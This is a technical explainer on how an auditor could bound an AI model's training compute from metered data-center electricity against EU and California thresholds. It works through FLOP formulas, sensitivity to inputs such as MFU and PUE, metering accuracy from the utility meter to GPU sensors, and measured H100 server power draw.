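# Bounding AI Training Compute from Data-Center Electricity Use

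## From a meter reading to a range of operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. Almost all the arithmetic in a large training run happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large run can use thousands of them for months.

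Outsiders have a reason to care about training compute because two laws set thresholds for it. In the European Union, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

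In both places, the developer calculates its own figure. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%, and it expects a written record of the assumptions. Someone outside the company who doubts the figure has little to check it against.

Every operation a chip executes uses energy, so a data center's metered electricity use limits how many operations its chips can have done. An auditor can use a meter reading and some stated assumptions to calculate upper and lower bounds on that number. The lower bound is less reliable than the upper bound because chips can use energy without doing much arithmetic.

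### The two usual estimates

People who estimate training compute normally count either the operations implied by a model's design or the hours its chips ran. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, explains both methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

Counting operations starts from what happens to one token, a word or piece of a word, during training. The token passes forward through the network, and in a typical layer each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes two FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. It needs two calculations of about the same size in every layer, one for the parameters themselves and one for the error that the layer hands back to the layer before it, so it costs four FLOP per parameter. The sum gives the standard formula for a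 large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For example, the European Commission calculates 7.5×10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them P should include only the parameters active for a given token. The formula gives the number of model FLOPs, which are the operations that the training algorithm requires, however the hardware carries them out.

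The chip-hour method needs no knowledge of the model. It multiplies the number of chips N by the time they ran L, by each chip's peak rate H, and by the fraction U of that peak which they achieved on average:

C = N × L × H × U

One of the Commission's examples is a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours on H100s, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (989×10^12 FLOP/s). At 50% utilization that gives about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

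A chip's peak rate depends on the precision of the number format it uses to store and multiply numbers. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 and INT8 use eight, though INT8 can represent only whole numbers. Using fewer bits per number lets a chip do more operations per second. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites Nvidia figures that put the peak of the A100, the H100's predecessor, at 19.5 TFLOP/s in FP32, 312 TFLOP/s in FP16 or BF16, and 624 trillion operations per second in INT8. The 989 TFLOP/s above is the H100's BF16 peak.

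Utilization is hard to estimate from outside. Chips run below their peak rate because they wait for data from memory and from other chips, and because not every workload divides evenly among them. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the rate of model FLOPs achieved divided by the chip's peak rate. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the institute fills gaps in its database. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since an outsider using chip-hours usually has to guess at utilization. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, puts the larger of its two models at 4.6×10^23 FLOP over some 88,000 hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, using utilization values that the developer measured while training the smaller model. Had it assumed 30%, its figure would have been 2.2 times lower. A difference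 that large would determine whether a model near the European line of 10^25 FLOP fell above or below it. It doesn't affect which side this model falls on, because even at full utilization those chip-hours amount to only 7.1×10^23 FLOP.

### Joules in place of chip-hours

A utility bill shows how much energy a data center used, but not how many chips ran or for how long. Dividing energy by a chip's average power gives chip-time. An accelerator that draws 600 W for an hour uses 0.6 kWh, so each 0.6 kWh that reached the accelerators corresponds to one chip-hour. The energy method is therefore the chip-hour method with N × L calculated from the meter reading. It also requires subtracting all the energy on the bill that did not go into the accelerators for the run in question.

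Suppose a meter shows 10 GWh over the period of a training run on H100s.

1. Take the run's share of the metered energy. If the site did nothing else, the share is 1, and 10 GWh is 3.6×10^13 J.
2. Divide by power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the facility's total energy divided by its IT energy. IT energy is what the servers, storage and network equipment use, without cooling and losses in the building's power supply. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead at all. With a PUE of 1.2, the IT energy is 3.0×10^13 J.
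3. Divide by the ratio of IT power to accelerator power, because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. With a ratio of 1.74, the accelerators received 1.7×10^13 J.
4. Multiply by the energy efficiency of computation, the operations done per joule. This is MFU times the peak rate, divided by the average power of a chip. With 40% MFU, 989 TFLOP/s and 600 W, it comes to 6.6×10^11 FLOP per joule.

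The answer is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. In one line, with E for metered energy, s for the run's share, k for the ratio of IT to accelerator power, and W for average chip power:

C = (E × s ÷ PUE ÷ k) × (MFU × H ÷ W)

Dividing the first bracket by W gives chip-seconds, and the expression then becomes the Commission's hardware formula. In the example, the chip-time is about 8 million H100-hours. Over 90 days, that would take about 3,700 chips, each accounting for about 1,250 W at the meter, for an average site load of 4.6 MW.

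*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states the same idea in continuous form. An inspector would multiply the chips' power at each moment by their operations per unit of energy at that moment, then add up the products over the period. The one-line version uses averages instead, which is all a monthly bill allows.

The conversion depends mostly on the efficiency figure, whose inverse is 1.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation. Kimpson and colleagues ran FP16 matrix multiplications on an A100 and measured between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, depending mainly on the values of the numbers multiplied. The 1.5 pJ figure falls within that range, but this is only a rough check, because the A100 is an older chip and a test that only multiplies matrices avoids most of the waiting that lowers MFU in a real run.

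### How far each input moves the answer

An auditor will know some of these inputs well and others hardly at all. The table below varies one input at a time, from a plausible value that gives a low result to one that gives a high result, and keeps the others as in the example.

| Input | Example value | Values tried | Result, in 10^25 FLOP | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run's share of metered energy | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.57 to 1.1 | 2.0× |
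| Number format | BF16 | BF16 to FP8 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 2.0× |
| MFU | 40% | 30% to 50% | 0.85 to 1.4 | 1.7× |
| Average chip power | 600 W | 700 to 500 W | 0.97 to 1.4 | 1.4× |
| IT power ÷ accelerator power | 1.74 | 1.9 to 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.4× |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.4 to 1.08 | 0.97 to 1.3 | 1.3× |

The run's share of the electricity ranks first because no physical limit keeps it above one half. If the run used a tenth of the electricity, the estimate drops tenfold. Other customers in the building can lower the share, but it may be well under 1 even when a developer has the site to itself, because the developer's other work can run on the same chips behind the same meter. The European Commission counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data toward a model's total, and if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. It leaves out evaluations,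 failed experiments with synthetic data, exploratory research, and the training of auxiliary models such as the reward models that score a model's outputs.

Number format is the next source of uncertainty, and disclosing the format removes it. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, as does Epoch AI in its database. Moving from BF16 to FP8 doubles the H100's peak rate, so at the same MFU and power it also doubles the FLOP per joule. The full doubling is an upper limit because FP8 training usually leaves some of the arithmetic in BF16. FP32 would cut the estimate severely (Kimpson and colleagues measured up to 19.5 pJ per operation in that format on their A100), but a developer with a large electricity bill has a strong reason to avoid it.

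MFU is the largest of the ordinary engineering uncertainties. The table uses Epoch AI's typical range for large training runs, which assumes that the chips were training. Baker and colleagues point out that utilization across all kinds of work ranges from below 1% to around 90%, so a floor depends heavily on knowing what the chips were doing.

For chip power, the top of the range is the H100's thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rated maximum of 700 W. Chips in use usually average less than that, and how much less has to be measured. The ratio of IT power to chip power also tends to come from ratings. Epoch AI divides the 10.2 kW rating of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server by the 5.6 kW rating of its accelerators and gets 1.82. The example assumes a slightly lower ratio of 1.74. A server's rating has to cover fans and processors running at full power, so the true ratio during training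 could be as low as 1.4. Switches and storage outside the server raise the ratio, so the range extends up to 1.9. PUE matters least. Epoch AI uses 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures, and the upper value of 1.4 allows for a less efficient building or a somewhat inaccurate published figure.

If the auditor knows that the run had the site to itself and used BF16, four inputs remain uncertain. 10 GWh corresponds to 5.7×10^24 FLOP if all four take the values that give the least compute, and to 2.4×10^25 FLOP if they take the values that give the most. This range extends about a factor of two on either side of the central estimate. That is narrower than the factor of three either way that Epoch AI allows for the highest confidence grade in its database, but much too wide to test a self-report against the Commission's 30% tolerance. If the auditor knows neither the number format nor the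 run's share of the site's electricity, the range widens to between 2.9×10^24 and 4.7×10^25 FLOP, a factor of about 16.

If a BF16 run is alone on its site and the other inputs fall within the ranges above, a reading below about 4.2 GWh puts the run under the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a reading above about 17 GWh puts it over. With a reading between those figures, the run could be on either side of the threshold. Both figures are ten times higher for California's threshold.

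Assuming that all four errors take their unfavorable values at once is pessimistic for an honest operator. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the overall spread would shrink from about fourfold to about twofold (adding the logarithms of the spreads in quadrature). MFU and chip power are clearly not independent, and their correlation narrows the auditor's range further. Chips that do more arithmetic per second generally draw more power, so 50% MFU is likelier at 700 W than at 500 W. Pairing high MFU with high power and low with low gives 0.71 and 0.59 trillion FLOP per joule, a spread of 1.2, compared with 2.3 if the two inputs are treated as unrelated.

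How closely energy use tracks the number of operations has to be measured, but people have often assumed it instead. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) tests MFU as a predictor of measured GPU power in language-model training that is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. Its survey of earlier work finds that one prominent method of converting FLOP to energy relied largely on theoretical efficiency figures. An operator can also deliberately change the energy used per operation. This energy rises with the square of the chip's supply voltage, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that it varies by a factor of about 1.5 across the normal range of voltage adjustment, roughly 10% up or down. Slower, lower-voltage chips do more operations per joule. To set a ceiling that holds even against someone trying to cheat, the auditor should base the calculation on the lowest-energy operation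 the chip can perform, and should not count on errors cancelling.

### Model FLOPs and hardware operations

Even with accurate measurements, the conversion can go wrong by confusing model FLOPs with hardware operations. The 6 × P × D formula counts model FLOPs, and developers' published figures usually do too. But energy use depends on hardware operations, which are the ones the chips actually execute. If a chip performs the same multiplication twice, it uses energy both times.

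Training runs routinely repeat work. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs later. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that executed 1.5×10^25 because of substantial recomputation. A forward pass accounts for a third of the model FLOPs, so recomputing every activation once adds only about a third to the total, and the extra half in this example would require further repetition. Crashes also add computation, because the chips must redo any steps completed since the last saved state.

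Whether recomputation distorts an energy estimate depends on which efficiency figure the auditor used. MFU counts only model FLOPs, so the formula above returns model FLOPs, and recomputation lowers the MFU for the same power. If the chips in the worked example executed 1.5 operations for every model FLOP, then at 40% MFU they were running at 60% of their peak, which is their hardware FLOPs utilization. The 10 GWh would then have powered 1.7×10^25 hardware operations, of which 1.1×10^25 were model FLOPs. An auditor who starts instead from a laboratory figure for energy per operation gets hardware operations, and cannot compare them directly with the developer's declared figure.

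The European Commission explicitly says that a provider need not count the recomputation of activations to save memory. SB 53 refers only to integer or floating-point operations and has no provision on repeated ones. So an auditor who has established from electricity alone that some chips executed 1.5×10^25 operations cannot tell whether the run was 10^25 FLOP with heavy recomputation or 1.5×10^25 FLOP with none, because both would use the same amount of electricity.

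Baker and colleagues suggest addressing this ambiguity with an agreed cap on the number of hardware operations a developer may perform per model FLOP. A cap of one would remove the ambiguity but also rule out recomputation, and they expect that to make training substantially less efficient.

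## Where electricity is metered, from the utility connection to the chip

The share of metered energy that reaches the accelerators depends on where the meter sits. Electricity usually enters a large site at high voltage, then passes through transformers, a backup power system, distribution units and each server's own power supply before it reaches a chip. Utilities and operators can take readings at each point. An auditor has to assume fewer inputs when the reading is taken closer to the chips.

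### The utility's meters

The revenue meter, which the utility uses for billing, measures all the electricity the site draws from the grid, including cooling, lighting and losses in the building's wiring. It does not measure power generated on site. The utility owns the meter, so the data center's operator has little opportunity to alter it.

Such a meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second and adds their product to a running total, as Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. For commercial customers, it usually logs the energy used every 15 minutes. In 2025, 84.7% of the 20.66 million commercial meters in the United States and 80.9% of the 1.04 million industrial ones were smart meters, which can log at 15-minute or hourly intervals. Since the running total never stops, the logging interval doesn't affect the energy measured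 over a long period, but it does affect how closely an auditor can match the readings to a run's dates. For a 90-day run, an error of 15 minutes at each end is 0.02% of the run's length. If the auditor has only monthly bills, the first and last could each include weeks of other work.

The American standard for these meters, ANSI C12.20, has accuracy classes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A class 0.5 meter must stay within 0.5% of a reference reading across the standard's test conditions. Meters made for large commercial and industrial customers generally meet one of the two tighter classes. These classes cover only the meter. On a high-voltage line, instrument transformers scale the current and voltage down to levels the meter can handle. The transformers add errors of up to 0.5–1%, according to *A Digital Twin of an Electrical Distribution Grid* (Xie, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which describes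 a dense network of meters on the Caltech campus.

Together, a class 0.5 meter and its transformers are therefore accurate to within about 1–1.5%. In the worked example, a 1.5% error in 10 GWh is 150 MWh, which changes the estimate of 1.1×10^25 FLOP by about 1.7×10^23 FLOP.

The utility also takes readings further upstream, on the feeders that leave a local substation. A feeder carries roughly 6 MW, so the 4.6 MW site in the worked example would use most of one feeder's capacity. The instruments there are mainly protective relays, which cut off the line during a fault. Utilities usually poll these relays every few seconds, but the relays measure power less accurately than revenue meters do. One Australian utility accepts errors of up to 5% from them, according to Parshall. An auditor could use a feeder reading to check the customer's meter independently, after subtracting the load of any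 other customers on the line.

### Checking that the readings add up

Energy is conserved, so the readings downstream of any point should add up to the reading at that point, less the losses in between. An energy balance subtracts the downstream total from the upstream reading, leaving a residual that consists of losses, meter errors and any unmetered load. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used energy balances across about 9,000 devices to locate cannabis growers who were stealing some 850 GWh a year, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

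Parshall used the Caltech data to test how small a residual can be. Two class 0.5 meters sit on either side of a substation transformer that carries about 1,200 kVA. (A kVA, or kilovolt-ampere, is a unit of voltage times current, and equals a kilowatt when the two rise and fall together.) He fitted one meter's readings to the other's using a week of data, then applied the same fit to two later weeks. Over averaging windows of 8 to 128 seconds, the scatter in the remaining difference was 0.11 to 0.26 kVA, or about 0.02% of the load. This is about 25 times smaller than the meters' rated error.

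The 0.02% figure measures precision, meaning how consistently the two meters follow changes in the load. It does not measure accuracy, because the fit included a constant, a scaling factor and a term for transformer losses, which together absorb any steady error. The result would have been the same if one meter always read 1% low. Parshall was looking for small, undeclared AI clusters being switched on, which depends on precision because a meter reading 1% low would still show a 26 kW step as 25.7 kW. An auditor adding up three months of energy needs accuracy, so the 1–1.5% rating still applies.

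In a second pair of sensors, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one consistently read between 52% and 59% of the other. Parshall could not tell from the data whether the current splits between two paths or someone applied a transformer ratio wrongly. Xie and colleagues list wrong transformer ratios among the common faults in real power systems. Such a fault can put a reading off by a factor of two, whatever the meter's accuracy class. An auditor who compared readings at two levels, without first fitting one to the other, would have a good chance of noticing it.

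Parshall also tried a full energy balance on part of the Caltech campus. He took the power flowing in through two substation transformers and subtracted the readings from ten building mains and the boards that connect on-site generation. The residual scattered by 3.6 to 5.3 kW. Switching on a cluster of 16 H100s, which draws about 26 kW with its cooling, would raise the residual by five to seven times that scatter. But the calculation needed a fitted constant of about 77 kW to cover transformer losses, and that constant would also absorb any steady unmetered load, so a cluster already running when monitoring began would not show up until it stopped. The balance also worked only after he multiplied one board's readings by 0.58, a correction he couldn't explain. Without it, the residual swung by about 30 kW in either direction.

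For a bound on training compute, a steady hidden load matters more than a sudden step. At the 4.6 MW site, a 1% calibration error is 46 kW, about what 37 H100s use at 1,250 W each. Comparing the utility's reading with the sum of the operator's readings could therefore reveal a hidden hall, but probably not a few hidden servers.

### Inside the building

The next meters are at the backup power system, which keeps the servers running through an outage, and at the distribution units that divide power among the racks in a hall. Their readings exclude cooling equipment that has its own supply, which removes most of the uncertainty in PUE. They also show each hall's electricity use separately, which helps estimate the training run's share if other customers use the building.

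These meters usually belong to the operator, and their quality varies. Older building and industrial systems typically record data every 1 to 15 minutes. Xie and colleagues report that, in their experience with utilities and campus facilities departments, the data often have gaps, calibration errors and wrong labels.

PUE also depends on where the operator measures IT energy, its denominator. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) defines IT energy as electricity measured at the plug. If an operator measures it at the backup system instead, the figure includes losses between there and the servers, and the PUE is too low. An auditor who divided the electricity on a utility bill by that PUE would overestimate the energy that reached the servers.

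A meter on a rack's power strip measures power at the plug, so PUE isn't needed. Servers also report their power use through a small management computer on the motherboard. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a tool for measuring the power use of language models, treats both kinds of reading as coarser than those from the chips. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes experiments that read the management computer once a second on a server with two GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's. The computer gave separate figures for processors, memory and fans, as well as a total.

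A server reading still includes a lot of power that doesn't go to the accelerators. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server has 12 fan modules, and their power counts as IT energy even though it is used for cooling. Adding up the readings from component sensors doesn't give the server's total either. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated external meter to a server with four H100s and subtracted the power reported by its GPU, processor and memory sensors. The sensors missed 783 W when the server was idle and 941 W when a stress test loaded the processors and memory. Both figures exceed the maximum rated power of an H100. Because the amount missed varies with load, an auditor can't correct for it with a single figure measured at idle.

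### Sensors on the chip

Most recent Nvidia GPUs measure their own power using small resistors in the supply line. Software can read the measurements through Nvidia's management library, NVML, or nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on it. The reading normally covers the whole GPU board, including its memory.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these sensors on more than 70 GPUs and compared some of them with an external meter. Nvidia's documentation at the time gave an accuracy of ±5 W, but they found that the error grows with power and is usually within ±5%, or ±35 W on a 700 W chip. They attribute the error mainly to manufacturing tolerances in the resistors. Nvidia's documentation now suggests ±5% as well, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

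Yang and colleagues also found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 produces a new reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers the chip's power during only 25 of them. When they ran short programs once and used the readings without correction, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. Repeating the programs with shifted timing reduced the average error to about 5%, which matched the calibration error of the cards they used.

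The gap matters much less for a long training run. At ten readings a second, a 90-day run produces almost 78 million readings per chip, which will cover every phase of the work unless the workload is synchronized with the sensor's 100-millisecond cycle. The calibration error doesn't shrink with time, but Yang and colleagues found no clear pattern in it by model or manufacturer. Errors should therefore partly cancel across thousands of chips, although Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed.

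How the software collects the readings can matter more than the sensor. Kocher and colleagues trained 500 small image-recognition models on one H100 and polled nvidia-smi ten times a second. In 39% of the training epochs (passes through the data), they got ten readings or fewer, although these epochs lasted 11.8 seconds on average. The correlation with the external meter was only 0.64 for single epochs, but 0.99 for complete training runs. When they read NVML directly, the correlation was 0.99 for both.

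NVML also has a cumulative energy counter, which works like the running total in a revenue meter. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter because NVML's power readings are one-second averages and can't capture short bursts of work.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* reports an almost perfect linear relationship between chip readings and external measurements on two older GPUs, plus a constant offset for the rest of the server. This high correlation does not rule out a constant percentage error.

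Evidence on newer hardware is patchier:

- On an RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation GPU, tests with the external meter in *PowerSensor3* (2025) showed reasonable agreement with NVML's instantaneous reading. An AMD card's built-in sensor matched more closely.
- On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a general-purpose processor in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading also included the processor and probably its memory. An auditor who took it for accelerator energy would count too much.
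- Nvidia's GB10, a smaller combined chip, provides no power or energy reading for its processor cores, its memory or the chip as a whole, according to *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026).
- For Blackwell GPUs, *Where Does the Energy Go?* uses the cumulative counters, but its consistency check compares two readings of processor power and doesn't test the GPU counters.

### What finer metering is worth

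Measurement error at the revenue meter hardly affects the final range for training compute. The meter and its transformers contribute an error of 1–1.5%, while the other inputs leave a fourfold range even for a BF16 run that is the only workload at the site. In their analysis of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter because random noise averages out over a long period. Calibration error doesn't average out, but an error this small makes little difference.

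Finer metering narrows the range by replacing assumptions with measurements. The table below applies the input ranges from the worked example to the same BF16 run. The spread is the highest estimate divided by the lowest and excludes meter error.

| Reading taken at | Typical interval | Usually controlled by | Inputs still assumed | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue meter | 15 minutes or an hour | Utility | PUE, ratio of IT to accelerator power, chip power, MFU | 4.1× |
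| Backup system or hall distribution unit | 1 to 15 minutes | Operator | Remaining distribution losses, power ratio, chip power, MFU | Just over 3.2× |
| Rack or server | Seconds to minutes | Operator | Power ratio, chip power, MFU | 3.0× to 3.2× |
| Chip | A second or less | Operator | Chip power, MFU | 2.3× |

If the operator provides a log of each chip's power over time, the auditor also knows the average chip power, and the only remaining unknown is MFU, with a spread of 1.7×.

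The largest possible gain is in estimating the run's share of the electricity, which the table holds fixed. With a reading for each server, an auditor can exclude servers that didn't work on the run. But the readings don't identify the job, so the auditor also needs the operator's scheduling records, or readings frequent enough to recognize training from its pattern.

Every row below the first depends on equipment the operator normally controls, and chip sensors are the easiest to interfere with. Yang and colleagues describe how some overclockers short-circuit the measuring resistors, which makes the sensor read too low and lets the card exceed its power limit. Kimpson and colleagues note that relying on a chip's own counters would require tamper-resistant ways of reading them and verified monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

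An energy balance cannot catch every false chip reading. If an operator made every chip sensor read 20% low on a site where the true ratio of IT to accelerator power was 1.4, the ratio would appear to be 1.75. That is almost the same as the 1.74 in the worked example, so the readings would look normal. An auditor who converted them at a fixed number of operations per joule would underestimate the computation by a fifth.

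A safer approach is to calculate the ceiling from the revenue meter, plus any power generated on site, and to lower it only based on readings the auditor can check. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an inspector could fit separate, physically secured meters to the power feeds of existing data centers. Such meters at the racks would reduce the spread to 3.2× without relying on the operator's sensors.

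## An H100 server measured during training at Brookhaven National Laboratory

An auditor has to know how much power a server draws while it trains a model, even with a good meter on every rack. Estimates often start from the manufacturer's rating because few operators publish measurements. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) compares the rating of an eight-GPU H100 server with measurements taken at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New York State. The researchers read the rack's power strips every minute while the server trained two models.

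One model was ResNet-152, an image classifier. The researchers trained it from scratch on 50,000 small pictures, going through the full set 200 times. They did this twice, with batch sizes of 512 and 4,096, meaning the model processed that many images before each update to its parameters. The other model was LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. They fine-tuned its language component, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For comparison, they ran GPU Burn, a stress test that multiplies matrices continuously, first by itself and then alongside a program that loaded the server's CPUs and memory.

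| Workload | Median power | Share of 10.2 kW rating | GPU utilization | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% | – | – | – |
| ResNet, batch of 512 | 4.68 kW | 46% | 36% | 26.8 h | 123 kWh |
| ResNet, batch of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 61% | 77% | 5.3 h | 30 kWh |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 kW | 78% | 93% | 8 h | 62 kWh |
| GPU Burn | 7.97 kW | 78% | 100% | 1 h | 8 kWh |
| GPU Burn with processors and memory | 8.43 kW | 83% | 100% | 1.3 h | 10.5 kWh |

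The server's highest power reading was 8.42 kW during the Llama training and 8.48 kW during the stress test, at least 1.7 kW below its rating.

The two ResNet runs trained the same network on the same images for the same number of epochs, so they required the same number of model FLOPs. The small-batch run used four times as much energy. It drew less power but took five times as long, probably because the chips had to wait for frequent memory transfers when batches were small. An auditor who converted both energy figures to FLOPs at one fixed efficiency would conclude that the small-batch run did four times as much computation.

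Idle power explains less than half of the difference. At its idle power of 1.86 kW, the server would have used about 50 kWh in 26.8 hours and about 10 kWh in 5.3 hours, which accounts for 40 of the 93 extra kilowatt-hours. The rest kept the chips active while they did little arithmetic.

### Why a busy chip can stay below its rating

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) explain in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that a server's rating is the sum of its components' maximum ratings. Training doesn't push every component to its maximum at once. At Brookhaven, loading the CPUs and memory on top of GPU Burn added 0.46 kW, most of which the Llama run didn't draw.

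The accelerators can also draw much less than their rated power, even when monitoring software shows almost full "GPU utilization". GPU utilization is the share of time in which a chip is running any program. A chip waiting for data from memory counts as busy, although its arithmetic circuits are mostly inactive and use less power.

The larger-batch ResNet run is an extreme case of high power draw with little computation. It drew 61% of rated power at 77% GPU utilization but averaged an estimated 3.7×10^11 FLOP/s, less than 0.01% of the server's BF16 peak. The estimate uses a formula from Newkirk and colleagues that gives about 7×10^8 FLOP per image for this network. The formula scales the operation count with image area, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of 49 if the software first enlarged the images from 32×32 pixels to the network's standard 224×224. Even then, the chips would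 have averaged less than 1% of that peak.

Language models can show a similar gap. In *Cooling Matters*, Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models on two H100 servers, one air-cooled and one liquid-cooled. GPU utilization was 93–96%, but each GPU drew 440–490 W of its rated 700 W and achieved 35–39 TFLOP/s, about 4% of its BF16 peak. That is roughly 8×10^10 operations per joule, an eighth of the efficiency in the 10 GWh worked example. These were small fine-tuning jobs that trained 3–4% of the parameters, so large pretraining runs should be much more efficient. But an auditor who sees only power and GPU utilization could not tell such a job from a pretraining run.

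### Adding runs on many servers

Measurements of one server don't capture the effects of thousands of chips exchanging data, so Newkirk and colleagues added power data that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware. The company's runs used up to 64 servers, or 512 H100s. The Brookhaven Llama run had the highest average draw of all nine workloads, at 7.79 kW per server, or 76% of the rating. A GPT-3 benchmark on 64 servers, the closest of the nine to real pretraining, averaged 7.67 kW per server over 57 minutes.

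The highest single reading was 8.76 kW, during a benchmark with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. This exceeds the 8.48 kW from the Brookhaven stress test, so that figure isn't a physical limit for every H100 server. The cloud company's servers had different processors and more memory than Brookhaven's, and the company took readings every two seconds instead of every minute.

Image training drew nearly constant power once it was under way, while power in the language-model runs repeatedly dropped and recovered as chips waited for each other's results, combined their updates or loaded data. The 70-billion-parameter run on 64 servers peaked at 8.76 kW and averaged 5.91 kW, although it lasted less than two minutes, so startup probably lowered the average. A revenue meter averages over these swings, but an auditor who multiplied a peak reading by a run's duration would overestimate the energy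 used.

Spreading the same job over eight servers instead of one raised energy use by 60% for the Llama benchmark and 148% for the ResNet benchmark. Startup probably exaggerates these increases too, since the eight-server runs took only four or five minutes, but they show that how a developer divides a job can change the operations per joule.

Newkirk and colleagues fitted a formula for average server power to these data:

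P = 1.86 kW + β × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

Here x is the FLOP each server performs per training step, and β is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for image models. Multiplying the formula's power by each workload's duration gave energy estimates that were off by 11.4% on average. Using rated power instead gave errors of 27% (for the chips alone) and 37% (for the whole server), though a figure caption in the same paper gives 22% and 42%. On four workloads outside the fitted data, the formula's error was 5.4%.

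The formula predicts energy from a known job, but an auditor can't usefully work back from energy to computation, because the formula uses operations per step rather than per second and its curve is almost flat. With base-10 logarithms, raising x 2,600-fold, from the smallest language-model value in the data to the largest, increases the predicted power only from 7.0 to 7.3 kW. The formula does show that a busy H100 server draws about 7 to 8 kW, a figure an auditor needs to convert energy into chip-hours.

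### Power outside the accelerators

The worked example multiplied chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the IT equipment. Epoch AI calculated this factor from two ratios. A server in Nvidia's GB200 system, which uses Blackwell chips, has a rated power 1.53 times that of its GPUs. Switches, management computers and other equipment outside the servers add another 14%. Both ratios come from specifications and a reference design rather than measurements, and neither is for the H100. Epoch AI gets a factor of 1.82 from the H100 server's specifications, but this also relies on rated power and excludes equipment outside the server.

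*Cooling Matters* reports chip power and server power for the same runs, so it can be used to check both factors. During language-model fine-tuning, the air-cooled server drew 1.67 to 1.70 times as much power as its GPUs, and the liquid-cooled server drew 1.42 to 1.46 times as much. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for outside equipment gives about 1.9 with air cooling and 1.6 to 1.7 with liquid. The 1.74 factor is therefore somewhat too low for the air-cooled server and somewhat too high for the liquid-cooled one.

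The difference comes mainly from fans: the air-cooled server had eight and the liquid-cooled server had four. Liquid cooling moves some of the power used for cooling out of the IT load and into the building's pumps and chillers, where it counts toward PUE. An auditor should therefore take the power ratio and the PUE from the same site. Combining the ratio of an air-cooled server with the PUE of a liquid-cooled building would subtract some of the cooling twice and make the estimated computation too low.

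No single factor converts chip power to server power at every load, because much of the power used outside the chips doesn't fall when the chips slow down. In the lightest workload in *Cooling Matters*, the air-cooled server's chips averaged 294 W each and the rest of the server used 2.1 kW, so the whole server used 1.89 times as much power as its chips. In the heaviest workload, the chips averaged 566 W each and the rest used 2.8 kW, for a ratio of 1.63.

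This matters when chips are often idle. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplies measured H100 power by 1.74 throughout, including for chips that drew only 130–220 W because they were idle about three-quarters of the time. For eight chips at 175 W, the factor adds 1.0 kW for everything else, about half of what the air-cooled server's other components used during its lightest workload.

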